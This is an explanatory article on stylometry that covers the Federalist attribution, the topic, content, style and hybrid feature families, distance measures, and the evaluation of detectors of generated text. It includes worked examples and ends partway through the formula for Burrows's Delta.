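# Topic, content, style and hybrid features in stylometry: which separate human authors and which separate generated text

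## What stylometry measures

Stylometry is the measurement of language to find out who wrote a text. Literary scholars apply it to anonymous plays, and investigators apply it to harassing messages and doubtful suicide notes. *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods* (Stamatatos, 2008) adds copyright disputes and the tracing of malicious software to its programmers. Stylometry is now also used to identify text generated by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) defines computational stylometry as the study of "writing style through quantitative textual patterns". Many of the patterns that separate one writer from another, however, come from what the writers chose to write about. Anyone can tell a film reviewer from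 a financial journalist by subject alone. How much of stylometry's success depends on subject and how much on writing habits has been an open question since the first experiments.

In *The Characteristic Curves of Composition* (1887), the American physicist T. C. Mendenhall counted the letters in each word of a novel and plotted how many words per thousand were of each length. He hoped that the curve would identify a writer as surely as a spectrum identifies hydrogen. But ten thousand words of Dickens and ten thousand of Thackeray gave very similar curves, with exactly 85 eleven-letter words in each, and he concluded that the test would need 100,000 words per writer. Subject matter was another problem. A correspondent who counted *A Christmas Carol* for him noticed that seven-letter words were more common where the name Scrooge came up often. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in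 an Authorship Problem*, met both problems again in *The Federalist*, the essays of 1787–88 in support of the US Constitution. Historians had attributed twelve of the essays sometimes to Alexander Hamilton and sometimes to James Madison. Sentence length was useless, since the two men averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. The rate of "war" varied with the subject, and Mosteller and Wallace called such words "contextual" and dangerous to rely on. They favoured function words, the grammatical words such as "by", "to" and "upon" that appear whatever the subject. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every thousand words, Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve papers to Madison.

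### Attribution, verification and detection

Authorship attribution means choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Detection means judging whether a language model wrote a text. A detector is a system that makes this judgement, a generator is a language model that writes text, and generated text is text written entirely by a generator. All three tasks can use the same measurements, and all three start with a text of uncertain origin and some samples of known origin.

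Attribution is the easiest task because the true author is on a list of candidates, so the investigator only has to find features that distinguish those people. According to *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2025), even short samples and older methods usually do well with fewer than about 20 candidates. Verification has no such list. The investigator has samples from the known author but can't collect a fair sample of everyone else's writing, and so has to decide how much similarity is enough to attribute a text to that author.

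Bevendorff and colleagues argue that detecting generated text is a verification problem, which means establishing whether a text sufficiently resembles the known output of a generator. They think it is a mistake to treat detection as attribution with two candidates, human and machine, as many developers do. Suppose a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, has learned to tell author A from a generator. If it is given a text by B, who is absent from its examples, it must still answer "A" or "generator". If B's prose is closer to the generator's than to A's, the classifier will label B's text as generated. Adding B's writing to the examples fixes the problem for B but not for everyone else whose writing is missing from them.

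PAN, a workshop series that has run public competitions in text forensics since 2007, made a similar choice. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes its detection task, which began in 2024, as the successor to its verification tasks. The argument depends, though, on generators becoming more human-like. The 2025 paper acknowledges that two-way sorting had worked well until then, because generated text often lay far outside the range of ordinary human writing.

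### From a text to a list of numbers

To compare texts, a program first turns each one into a list of numbers, a feature vector. Every place in the list belongs to one measurement, or feature, and every text gets the same places in the same order. Here is an invented passage:

> The ferry was late again, so we waited on the harbour wall and watched the crab boats unload. Nobody minded; nobody ever does.

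"The" accounts for three of the 23 words, so its entry in the vector is 3/23, or 0.13. Dividing by the length puts long and short texts on the same scale. The entry for "upon" is zero. Another entry is the average word length, which is 100 letters divided by 23 words, or 4.3. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries and need far more text than this, because in two sentences nearly every count is either zero or due to chance.

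Counts of single words discard word order. In an example from Stamatatos, "take on", "the second take" and "take a bath" each add one to the count for "take", even though the word is used differently in each. N-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, characters or grammatical tags, keep some of the order. "Crab boats" is a word bigram (n = 2), and "har", "arb" and "rbo" are the first three character trigrams (n = 3) of "harbour". Spaces and punctuation marks count as characters, so "ed;" is also a trigram. Longer n-grams preserve more context but also more of the text's subject matter.

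With the vectors in hand, an investigator can train a classifier or measure a distance. The simpler of the two analyses by Mosteller and Wallace was a classifier of the plainest sort, a weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the rate of the first word in a paper, w₁ is that word's weight, and so on down the list. They chose the weights so that Hamilton's papers would score high and Madison's low. They used about half of the papers of known authorship to pick and weight the words, then tested the result on the other half, because words that work best on the texts used to select them tend to do worse on new ones. They scored the disputed papers only after this test.

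Distance-based methods need no such training. The program measures the distance between two vectors and picks the nearest candidate or, in verification, accepts the match if the distance is small enough. A candidate can be represented by an author profile, which is the average of the vectors of that author's texts.

### The four families

This leaves open which features to count. One scheme sorts them into four families by what they are meant to record, and each family covers different features of the ferry passage.

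| Family | What the numbers are | What the ferry passage supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Estimated shares of the text given to each of a set of subjects | Perhaps 0.8 for boats and coasts, 0.2 for travel |
| Content | Frequencies of words and word sequences, ideally without function words | "ferry", "harbour", "unload"; the pair "crab boats" |
| Style | Function words, punctuation, word length, vocabulary richness | "the" three times; one semicolon; 4.3 letters per word; 18 words that occur only once |
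| Hybrid | Character n-grams above all | "har" and "cra" from the nouns; "ed" plus a space, twice; "ed;" once |

Style features appeal mainly because of function words, which Stamatatos observes that writers use largely without thinking and whatever the topic. There is no agreed list of these words, though. The lists he surveyed range from 150 to 675 words, and a word like "nobody" could be included or left out. Measures of vocabulary richness, such as the number of words that occur only once, are even less reliable because they change with the length of the text, and he advises against relying on them alone.

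The features in the hybrid row are called hybrid because a count of trigrams mixes grammar, punctuation and subject matter. The trigram "ed;" records a past tense and a fondness for semicolons. Here "har" comes from "harbour", so it reflects the subject, but in another text it could come from "hard" or "share". Trigram counts also tolerate typing errors. A count of whole words treats "harbuor" as a new word, but its trigrams "har" and "arb" still match those in "harbour".

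Topic and content features both describe vocabulary. Content features are raw word counts, while topic features come from a topic model, usually latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which describes each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. The model infers the topics from which words occur together across many texts, so nobody has to name them beforehand. A second invented sentence reads, "Trawlers crowded the quay while gulls fought over the nets." The only word it shares with the ferry passage is "the", so a comparison of content finds no overlap. A topic model trained on many texts in which "quay", "trawler" and "harbour" appear together would assign both passages a large share of the same topic.

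Authors can also share topics but differ in content. Two reporters may both cover shipping, one always writing "harbour" and the other "port". Their topic shares would be nearly identical but their content counts would differ, and that difference arguably reflects habit more than subject. A method that combined topic and content features could not show whether it had recognised a reporter's subject or choice of words. The distinction also matters in real data. Of the three collections measured in *Whodunit?* (Ai, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the one made up largely of generated news articles had the widest differences between authors in topic and the narrowest in content.

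### Where the scheme comes from

The scheme goes back to Sari, Stevenson and Vlachos (2018), who asked in *Topic or Style?* why features that identify authors well in one collection of texts do poorly in another. They worked with legal judgments, newswire stories and film reviews. Following earlier work by Abbasi and Chen and by Stamatatos, they divided their features into style, content and hybrid, and they took the function words out of the content group. They then left out each group in turn and measured how far accuracy fell. They used topic to describe the collections rather than to identify authors. They ran LDA over each collection to measure how much its authors differed in subject, and used the result to predict which of the three groups would matter most there.

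Ai and colleagues trained a neural network to attribute texts. To learn when it succeeded, they measured how far apart the authors in each collection were in each of four kinds of feature (topic, style, content and hybrid). In one collection, 19 of the 20 "authors" were text generators, so they were applying a scheme designed for people mostly to machines. They used the four measures only to describe the authors, not to attribute texts. A study of this kind can show that two authors differ in content without showing that content would be enough to identify either.

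The two papers may also define "content" differently. Ai and colleagues define it as the frequencies of the most common words and word sequences, with no mention of removing function words. The few dozen most common words in a collection are mostly function words, as Stamatatos points out, so a content measure that keeps them partly measures style. His survey avoids the problem by sorting features by the software needed to extract them, which makes "the" and "harbour" both lexical features. The four families are more useful for asking what a method has picked up on, but the divisions between them depend on decisions such as whether to keep function words.

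### Accuracy, AUROC and false positives

The usual measure for attribution is accuracy, the share of texts that a method assigns to the right author. Accuracy means little without the number of candidates, because guessing would be right 50% of the time with two equally prolific authors but only 2% of the time with fifty.

Accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a detector, because its two kinds of error have very different consequences. Suppose a detector scores each of ten texts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for texts more likely to be generated. The five human texts score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and the five generated texts score 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector labels nine of the ten texts correctly, an accuracy of 90%. But its false positive rate, the share of human texts it labels as generated, is one in five, or 20%.

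AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen generated text scores above a randomly chosen human one, and guessing gives 0.5. The ten texts make 25 such pairs. In only one pair does the generated text score lower than the human one (0.55 against 0.60), so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96.

Raising the cut-off to 0.65 leaves accuracy at 90% and AUROC at 0.96, but it lowers the false positive rate to zero, because the one mistake is now a generated text classified as human. The student whose text scored 0.60 is wrongly flagged at the lower cut-off but not at this one.

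Papers on detection often also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025, *Unibuc*). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are generated, and recall is the share of generated texts that the detector flags. At the first cut-off, precision is 5/6 and recall is 5/5, so F1 is 0.91.

A detector with a high AUROC can still wrongly flag a fair number of human texts. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.996 for a simple detector based on word frequencies. The detector did not classify 66 of 1,277 human texts (about 5%) as human, though some of those may be cases where it declined to answer, which PAN allows. Bevendorff and colleagues (2025) object that a single AUROC figure hides the trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and that neither AUROC nor the false positive rate accounts for how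 common generated text is. For example, if 50 essays in a batch of 1,000 are generated, a false positive rate of 5% produces about 48 false accusations, nearly as many as the correct ones even if the detector catches every generated essay.

### Three views of what identifies an author

Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about which features are reliable. Some hold that style alone identifies an author, since habits persist when the subject changes. Others argue that people return to the same subjects and use the same words for them, so ignoring this evidence makes identification needlessly hard. A third group prefers features that mix style and content, especially character n-grams. The answer depends on which features still work when an author takes up a new subject, and on whether a text generator has habits in the sense that a person does. Human drafts that a language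 model has revised are harder to classify, because the ideas may come from the person and the wording from the model.

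## How topic, content, style and hybrid features are computed and compared

To get one number for each feature family, a program counts the family's features in each text, averages the counts for each author, measures the distance between every pair of authors and averages those distances over the collection. Choosing which words to keep and how to scale the counts can change a distance more than a thousandfold, as small worked examples will show.

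### Counting the features

Sari and colleagues counted 728 features in each text:

| Family | Features | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Function words | 174 |
| Style | Letters of the alphabet | 26 |
| Style | Punctuation marks | 12 |
| Style | Digits 0 to 9 | 10 |
| Style | Average word length; number of short words | 2 |
| Style | Percentage of digits; percentage of capital letters | 2 |
| Style | Vocabulary richness (words that occur once; words that occur twice) | 2 |
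| Content | Most common single words, word bigrams and word trigrams | 300 |
| Hybrid | Most common character bigrams and trigrams | 200 |

Function words make up about three quarters of the style features. The study kept only the 100 most common n-grams of each kind, because it aimed to compare the feature families rather than maximize accuracy. It also removed function words from the content features. If this is done before bigrams are formed, "the ferry was late" yields the bigram "ferry late", which the writer never wrote.

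Ai and colleagues followed this scheme closely for style and hybrid features. It is unclear whether they, too, removed function words from the content features, which could matter a great deal when the features are compared by cosine distance.

### Inferring the topics

Word counts come straight from the text, but topic shares require a model. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the usual one, LDA. LDA treats a text as if the writer first chose what share of it each topic would get, say 0.8 for boats and 0.2 for travel. For each word, the writer then picked a topic at random according to those shares, and a word at random according to that topic's word probabilities. A program works backwards from the actual words to the topics and shares that would most plausibly have produced them.

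It does so in rounds. Take a text of four words, "harbour", "crab", "boats" and "late", and two topics, boats and travel. Suppose "harbour" is five times as likely under the boats topic as under travel, "crab" nine times and "boats" four times, while "late" is four times as likely under travel. The program starts by giving each topic half of the text, so the chance that "harbour" came from the boats topic is 5/6, or 0.83. The chances for the other three words are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20. The average of the four, 0.68, becomes the new share for boats. A second round with 0.68 in place of 0.5 gives 0.78, because the larger share for boats raises the chance for every word, including "late". Later rounds take the share to about 0.94, where it stops changing.

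A real program also has to estimate the topics themselves. In each round, it uses all the texts in the collection to re-estimate how likely each word is under each topic, so words that often occur together gradually end up in the same topic. The full model includes a prior assumption about how evenly texts are divided among topics. This prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole sets of topic shares. Exact calculation is impractical, so Blei and colleagues used approximate methods that alternate in much this way between estimating each text's topic shares and each topic's word probabilities.

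The researcher chooses the number of topics in advance, and both Sari's group and Ai's group used 20 for their main analyses.

### From texts to an author profile

For an author who wrote n texts with vectors x₁ to xₙ, the author profile, or average vector, is

v = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Suppose reporter A has written two articles, and a topic model with three topics (shipping, finance and weather) gives them shares of (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A's topic profile is the average of the two, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Reporter B's two articles have shares of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), so B's profile is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Each profile sums to one, as the shares for each article do.

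Averaging across an author's texts makes the feature rates more stable. One of the blog collections that Ai and colleagues studied has 50 authors, whose posts average 124 words. In a post that short, the rate of almost any word depends on chance. But each author contributed nearly 1,500 posts on average, so a typical profile draws on about 180,000 words. Each text counts equally in the average, whatever its length.

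The average also discards the variation between an author's texts. A reporter who writes every article half about shipping and half about finance has the same profile as one who alternates between the two subjects. The distance between two profiles doesn't show how much the authors' texts overlap. If A averages 5 commas per hundred words and B averages 6, the profiles are the same distance apart however much the texts vary, but an investigator can easily tell the texts apart when each stays within 0.1 of its author's average and can hardly do so when they stray by 3 in either direction.

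### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To compare topic profiles, both groups used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a distribution P with a reference distribution M:

KL(P‖M) = p₁ ln(p₁/m₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/m₂) + … + pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ)

Each term takes the ratio of the two shares for one topic and weights its logarithm by P's share. Used directly on two authors, this has two drawbacks. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ, and the result is infinite if P covers a topic that Q never touches. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both by comparing each author with the average of the two:

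JSD(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

For the two reporters, P is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so M is (0.45, 0.25, 0.30). The calculation runs:

KL(P‖M) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.30) = 0.155

KL(Q‖M) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.30) = 0.148

JSD(P,Q) = ½(0.155 + 0.148) = 0.151

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, which gives 0.218.

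Identical profiles score zero. The maximum is ln 2 (about 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit), which two authors reach when they have no topic in common. M is then half of P wherever P is above zero and half of Q wherever Q is above zero, so every ratio in both sums is 2 and every logarithm is ln 2.

Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, explain what a figure in bits means for words, and the same explanation applies to topics. If we choose one of the two reporters by tossing a coin and draw a word at random from that reporter's work, identifying the reporter takes one bit of information. Knowing only the word's topic provides 0.218 bits of it on average.

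Sari and colleagues averaged this divergence over all pairs of authors in each of their collections, and repeated the exercise with different numbers of topics:

| Number of topics | Legal judgments (3 authors) | Film reviews (62) | Newswire (10) | Newswire (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.205 | 0.179 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.319 | 0.328 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.163 | 0.340 | 0.333 |

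The judges write about the most similar subjects and the journalists about the most varied, regardless of the number of topics in the model. The figures themselves are less stable, as the judges' figure grows fivefold between 3 and 50 topics, and the two newswire collections swap ranks and then swap back. Sari and colleagues do not assume that the scale is linear, so one cannot conclude that film reviewers are half as different from one another as journalists. They also do not state whether the figures are in nats or bits, which readers need to know to compare them with those of other studies.

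### Cosine distance

For content, style and hybrid features, Ai and colleagues used cosine distance. It treats each profile as an arrow and depends on the angle between the two arrows:

cosine distance = 1 − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1, which is the maximum for word rates because they can't be negative. The distance depends only on direction, so it doesn't change when every entry is multiplied by the same positive factor. For example, the raw word counts of a text and of two copies of it joined together have a distance of 0.

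Style vectors can be compared with cosine distance but not with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence compares distributions, so its inputs must be shares of a whole that sum to one. A style vector holds an average word length, a percentage of capitals and the rates of various words and marks, which are not parts of any single whole. Cosine distance accepts any list of numbers as long as it isn't all zeros.

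But cosine distance gives the most weight to the largest numbers. If one of the two shipping reporters writes "harbour" four times in every thousand words and the other writes "port" just as often, their profiles on those two words are (0.004, 0) and (0, 0.004), and the cosine distance is 1, the maximum. Adding "the", which both use at a rate of 0.06, reduces the distance to 0.004. The reporters still differ as much in their use of "harbour" and "port", but "the" is so much more frequent that both arrows point almost straight along its axis.

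If Ai and colleagues left function words among their content features, their content distances would mostly reflect small differences in the use of "the", "of" and "and". Removing function words first, as Sari and colleagues did, would give a much larger distance between the same two authors.

### Scale and standardisation

This affects style features more because they come in different units. Suppose two authors both average 4.5 letters per word. For the first, "the" makes up 0.06 of all words and there are 0.05 commas per word. For the second, the figures are 0.03 and 0.09. The first uses "the" twice as often, and the second uses nearly twice as many commas. Yet the cosine distance between (4.5, 0.06, 0.05) and (4.5, 0.03, 0.09) is about 0.00006. Removing word length, which is the same for both and so can't distinguish them, makes the distance some 2,400 times larger, about 0.15.

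Hamilton used "upon" more often than Madison, but by the same arithmetic, this difference would add only about two ten-millionths to the cosine distance if their vectors also contained an average word length of 4.5.

Standardisation puts features on a common scale. For each feature, the program subtracts the average over the collection and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values typically spread:

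z = (x − average) / standard deviation

Suppose the averages in the example are 4.4 for word length, 0.045 for "the" and 0.07 for commas, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.02. The first author's standardised values are then (0.5, 1.5, −1.0) and the second's are (0.5, −1.5, 1.0), which gives a cosine distance of 1.86. The distance can exceed 1 because standardised values can be negative, and it reaches 2 when the arrows point in opposite directions. The two authors depart from the average in nearly opposite ways, which the original distance of 0.00006 did not show.

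Standardising has drawbacks. It gives a rare and erratic feature the same weight as a common and steady one, and it makes the distance between two authors depend on who else is in the collection. A study that compares whole collections would have to calculate the averages and standard deviations from all the collections together. Standardising each collection separately would give every feature the same spread in each one, which would remove much of the difference the study is meant to measure.

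The paper by Ai and colleagues does not mention standardisation, and the instructions published with their code, *Contra-X* (Ai, Wang and colleagues, 2022), cover data preparation and model training but not the feature analysis. So it is unclear whether the features in the style vectors were on a common scale. They include both the average word length and the number of short words. If the second is an unscaled count, it would run to dozens even in a post of 124 words and would outweigh everything else in the vector. The style distances might then reflect the length of people's posts more than their use of function words or punctuation.

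### One number for a whole collection

The last step combines the distances between authors into a single figure for each family. With |A| authors in a collection, Ai and colleagues define it as

v = (1/|A|²) × the sum of d(i, j) over all pairs of authors i and j

where d is the Jensen-Shannon divergence for topic and the cosine distance for the other three families. Dividing by |A|² amounts to counting every author's distance from himself or herself, which is zero, as one of the pairs. Take three authors whose distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each distance counts twice, once in either direction, so the sum is 1.8 and the result is 1.8/9, or 0.2. The true average between different authors is 0.3. The shortfall shrinks as the number of authors grows, from 10% with ten authors to 2% with fifty, so the formula slightly understates the differences in small collections. It isn't enough to change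 the order of the three collections in Ai's results for any family.

An average over pairs can also hide an unusual author. In the newswire collection with 50 authors, Sari and colleagues found one journalist who wrote mainly about gold, exploration, Canada and Indonesia, subjects that the others rarely covered. Any method based on topic would pick out this journalist at once, but only 49 of the 1,225 pairs (4%) include the journalist, so the effect on the average is small.

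Ai and colleagues then divided the figures for each family by the largest among their three collections, so that the maximum in each column is 1. Two of the collections consist of blogs, one by the ten most prolific authors in a larger set and the other by the fifty most prolific:

| Collection | Content | Style | Hybrid | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bloggers | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
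| Fifty bloggers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The missing 1.00 in the topic column belongs to the third collection, which consists mostly of generated news.

The figures can be compared down a column but not along a row. By this measure, the ten bloggers differ from one another slightly more in topic than the fifty do, and about a third as much in style. But the 0.85 for topic and 0.34 for style in the first row do not mean that the ten bloggers are easier to tell apart by topic than by style. For example, if the raw topic figures for two collections were 0.020 and 0.017, and the raw style figures were 0.50 and 0.17, the second collection would have 0.85 for topic and 0.34 for style after rescaling, even though its raw style figure is ten times its raw topic figure.

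The raw figures wouldn't help much, because they come from different formulas. The divergence between the two reporters' topic profiles is 0.151 in nats and 0.218 in bits. Some researchers take the square root of the divergence, which behaves more like an ordinary distance, and get 0.39 or 0.47 respectively. The cosine distance between the same profiles is 0.45.

The large gap in style between the two blog collections is a little odd, because both come from the same source and the ten authors should be among the fifty. The other forty bloggers must account for the difference. Their habits may really be more varied, but a few blogs with very long posts or unusual formatting could have the same effect if the features were not put on a common scale.

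For individual pairs of authors, Ai and colleagues also combined the four families into one distance. They divided each family's distance by that family's largest distance in the collection, then averaged the four results. This weights the families equally, whether or not they help to distinguish authors. It also lets a single extreme pair set the scale for every other pair in that family.

### Other distances, other results

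Investigators can use either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or cosine distance to compare topic shares. Both also work on word frequencies, though the divergence requires scaling the frequencies to sum to one. The choice of measure can change which authors appear closest. Suppose one author has topic shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0.0), a second (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and a third (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). By the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the second author is much further from the first (0.037 nats) than from the third (0.012), because the divergence gives more weight to taking up a new topic than to doubling a minor one. By cosine distance, the second author is closer to the first (0.018) than to the third (0.024).

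Only a test on texts of known authorship can show which distance works better. Shade and Altmann ran such a test on 13,524 English books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of copyright-free works. They drew up ten samples, each with 1,000 pairs of books by the same author and 1,000 pairs by different authors. Their score was the chance that a same-author pair has a smaller distance than a different-author pair, which is the AUROC. A score like this puts all distances on one scale, whatever their units, so it allows the comparison between kinds of feature that Ai's rescaled figures do not. They repeated the test with books on the same subject or on different ones:

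| What the distance compares | Distance | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of words used | Jaccard | 0.796 | 0.633 |
| Word frequencies | Standard Jensen-Shannon | 0.829 | 0.641 |
| Word frequencies | Generalised Jensen-Shannon | 0.874 | 0.675 |
| Embeddings | Angular | 0.860 | 0.697 |

The Jaccard distance is one minus the share of the two books' combined vocabulary that appears in both. An embedding is a list of numbers, 384 in this case, produced by a neural network that places texts of similar meaning close together. The angular distance is the angle between two embeddings as a fraction of 180 degrees.

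The generalised divergence, which was the best at telling authors apart, has an extra setting, α. It rests on a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the generalised entropy:

H(P) = (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₖ^α − 1) / (1 − α)

The divergence is H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q). As α approaches 1, this becomes the standard version, and a lower α gives more weight to rare words. If one word is 400 times as frequent as another, raising both frequencies to the power 0.65 reduces the ratio to about 49. The best α was 0.65 for authors and 0.6 for subjects.

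Shade and Altmann had thought that common words might be better for identifying authors and rare words for identifying subjects, so they were surprised that the two values were so close. One explanation is that authors tend to stick to a subject, so the test for authors partly tested for subject. They therefore repeated the test with books on a single subject from a single 50-year period. The best value varied more from sample to sample but still averaged only 0.7. Rare words seem to help identify authors even among books on the same subject. This may not be entirely due to authors' habits, because novels in a series share character names, and choosing books with the same library subject label doesn't remove those names.

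The margin over embeddings is small, and Shade and Altmann chose the value 0.65 using the same samples on which they report the score, which may inflate the score slightly. They also did not try cosine distance on word frequencies, so the result doesn't show that Ai and colleagues should have used a divergence for their content features. The books were reduced to lower-case words, so the comparison didn't use punctuation or capitals.

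Embeddings did better than word frequencies on samples of 10 to 1,000 words, a range that includes most blog posts and news articles. Two samples from the same source never match exactly, so a divergence computed from their word frequencies is above zero even when it should be zero, and the excess is larger in shorter samples. By Shade and Altmann's formula, ten times as much text reduces the excess by about 63% for the standard divergence but by only about 18% when α is 0.65.

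Cosine distance performed poorly in another large comparison. *Text Clustering with Styles* (Kocher, 2017) used 24 distances to predict writers' gender and age group in 13 collections covering four languages, and cosine distance was never among the best five. It also did worse than several others at finding pairs of texts by the same person in French and English literature. The Canberra distance, one of the better performers in predicting gender and age, divides the difference in each feature by the sum of the two values. For the two authors with the same average word length, that gives 0 for word length, 0.33 for "the" and 0.29 for commas. This prevents features with large values from dominating those with small values, which is part of what standardisation does.

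Scale may also explain why other researchers have had good results with cosine distance, which Kocher applied to plain relative frequencies. In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) studied Burrows's Delta, a distance between standardised frequencies of common words. They found that the decisive improvement in recent versions of Delta was reducing every vector to the same length, which cosine distance does automatically. They concluded that the pattern of deviations from the average across many common words identifies an author, and that the size of those deviations matters less. Cosine distance can detect that pattern only after standardisation has turned the frequencies into deviations.

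## The view that style alone identifies an author

Evert and colleagues concluded that a pattern spread over many common words identifies an author. If so, an investigator may not need the subject of a text. Supporters of this view point out that a writer's subjects change from text to text, and that two writers can share a subject. Kestemont, Stover and colleagues (2016) note in *Authenticating the writings of Julius Caesar* that scholars once based attributions on a writer's rare and striking words, but that forgers and admirers notice and copy such words.

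Grammatical words appear often in every text, whatever its subject. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Finding patterns*, the thirty most common words typically make up a third of a text. Kestemont and colleagues cite psycholinguistic research suggesting that people have less conscious control over grammatical elements than over other words, and infer that function words are relatively hard to forge.

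The case for style is strongest when the candidate authors write about the same subject. Hamilton and Madison supported the same cause in the same series of essays, under a shared pseudonym, so a reader could hardly tell them apart by subject.

### The Federalist study

Mosteller and Wallace used the weighted sum only as a secondary analysis. Their main study used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating the odds on a hypothesis as evidence comes in. They began with 165 words and kept 30. "Upon" formed a group of its own, and eight others were very common: "also", "an", "by", "of", "on", "there", "this" and "to". Most of the others were rarer. For example, "whilst" and "innovation" pointed to Madison, and "enough" and "probability" to Hamilton.

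Suppose Hamilton uses a word h times per thousand words and Madison m times. If it occurs x times in a paper of w thousand words, it adds this much to the logarithm of the odds:

x ln(h/m) − w(h − m)

A positive result favours Hamilton and a negative one Madison. Mosteller and Wallace illustrate the method with simplified rates for three words in a paper of 2,000 words:

| Word | Hamilton's rate | Madison's rate | Count in the paper | Contribution |
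|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 | −2.27 |
| an | 6.0 | 4.5 | 7 | −0.99 |
| because | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.10 |

The total is −3.16. If the two men were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 24 to 1 for Madison (e to the power 3.16). "Also" alone would give 10 to 1. The absence of "because" counts slightly for Hamilton, who used it a little less often than Madison.

The formula assumes that an author uses a word at a steady rate, but words such as "his" come in bursts. Mosteller and Wallace therefore repeated the analysis with the negative binomial distribution, which lets the rate vary from paper to paper. In one of Madison's papers, "according" was unusually frequent and contributed −9.52 under a steady rate but only −2.48 under a varying one. They also moved the two authors' rates closer together to allow for having chosen the words that best separated these samples.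 Madison's observed rate for "also" was 0.70 per thousand words and Hamilton's was 0.28, but the calculation used 0.67 and 0.31.

With the more cautious distribution, the method assigned all 98 papers of known authorship to the right man. This test was weaker than it sounds, because the rates came from the same papers and 20 of Madison's 50 were slices of a single pamphlet. The twelve disputed papers had not been used to estimate the rates, and the method assigned all of them to Madison. After discounts for correlated words and for approximations, the odds for Madison were 80 to 1 for No. 55, the weakest case, and 800 to 1 for No. 56, the next weakest. Mosteller and Wallace thought that even odds of thousands to one might be too high, given the chance of blunders or that Madison had heavily rewritten Hamilton's drafts.

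Mosteller and Wallace were surprised that the eight very common words contributed most to their attribution of the disputed Federalist papers. "Upon" contributed the second most. Their word list also included "innovation" and "probability", which are hardly function words, but the attribution did not depend on them.

The simpler analysis gives more direct evidence for the style view. Mosteller and Wallace sorted the words by how much they expected the subject to affect them. They then measured how far apart each group placed the two authors, in standard deviations, first on the papers used to choose and weight the words and then on papers they had held back:

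| Words | Papers used for selection | Papers held back |
|---|---|---|
| "upon" | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Rarer function words and abstract adverbs ("whilst", "commonly") | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Mainly common function words ("by", "on", "there") | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Pronouns and auxiliary verbs (only "would" survived selection) | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| More meaningful words ("language", "vigor") | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Words most likely to depend on subject ("destruction") | 1.3 | 0.3 |

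The meaningful words lost at least two thirds of their power on new papers, while the two larger groups of function words lost less than a third. The test was small, with only five meaningful words. The improvement in "would" may not reflect habit. Mosteller and Wallace suggest that it could have arisen because Madison's held-back texts came from his pamphlet on neutral trade instead of *The Federalist*.

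In *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers*, Rudman objects to how Mosteller and Wallace prepared their texts. They recorded how they treated quotations, numerals and similar items in a "little book of decisions", which they never published and is now lost, so nobody can repeat the study exactly. He also argues that none of the many *Federalist* studies used a valid text of the essays. Mosteller and Wallace did check the effect of changes between editions. The largest effect came from one "upon" that an editor had deleted from No. 58. Restoring it moved the log odds from −18.0 to −15.2, still overwhelmingly for Madison. Differences between editions therefore seem unlikely to overturn their conclusion.

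### Burrows's Delta and Cosine Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows later devised a simpler measure, Delta, that copes with many candidates. As Hoover, in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, explains, the investigator first lists the commonest words in the whole collection (Burrows used 150) and standardises their frequencies. Delta is the average difference between two texts' standardised values, ignoring the sign:

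Δ = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) / n

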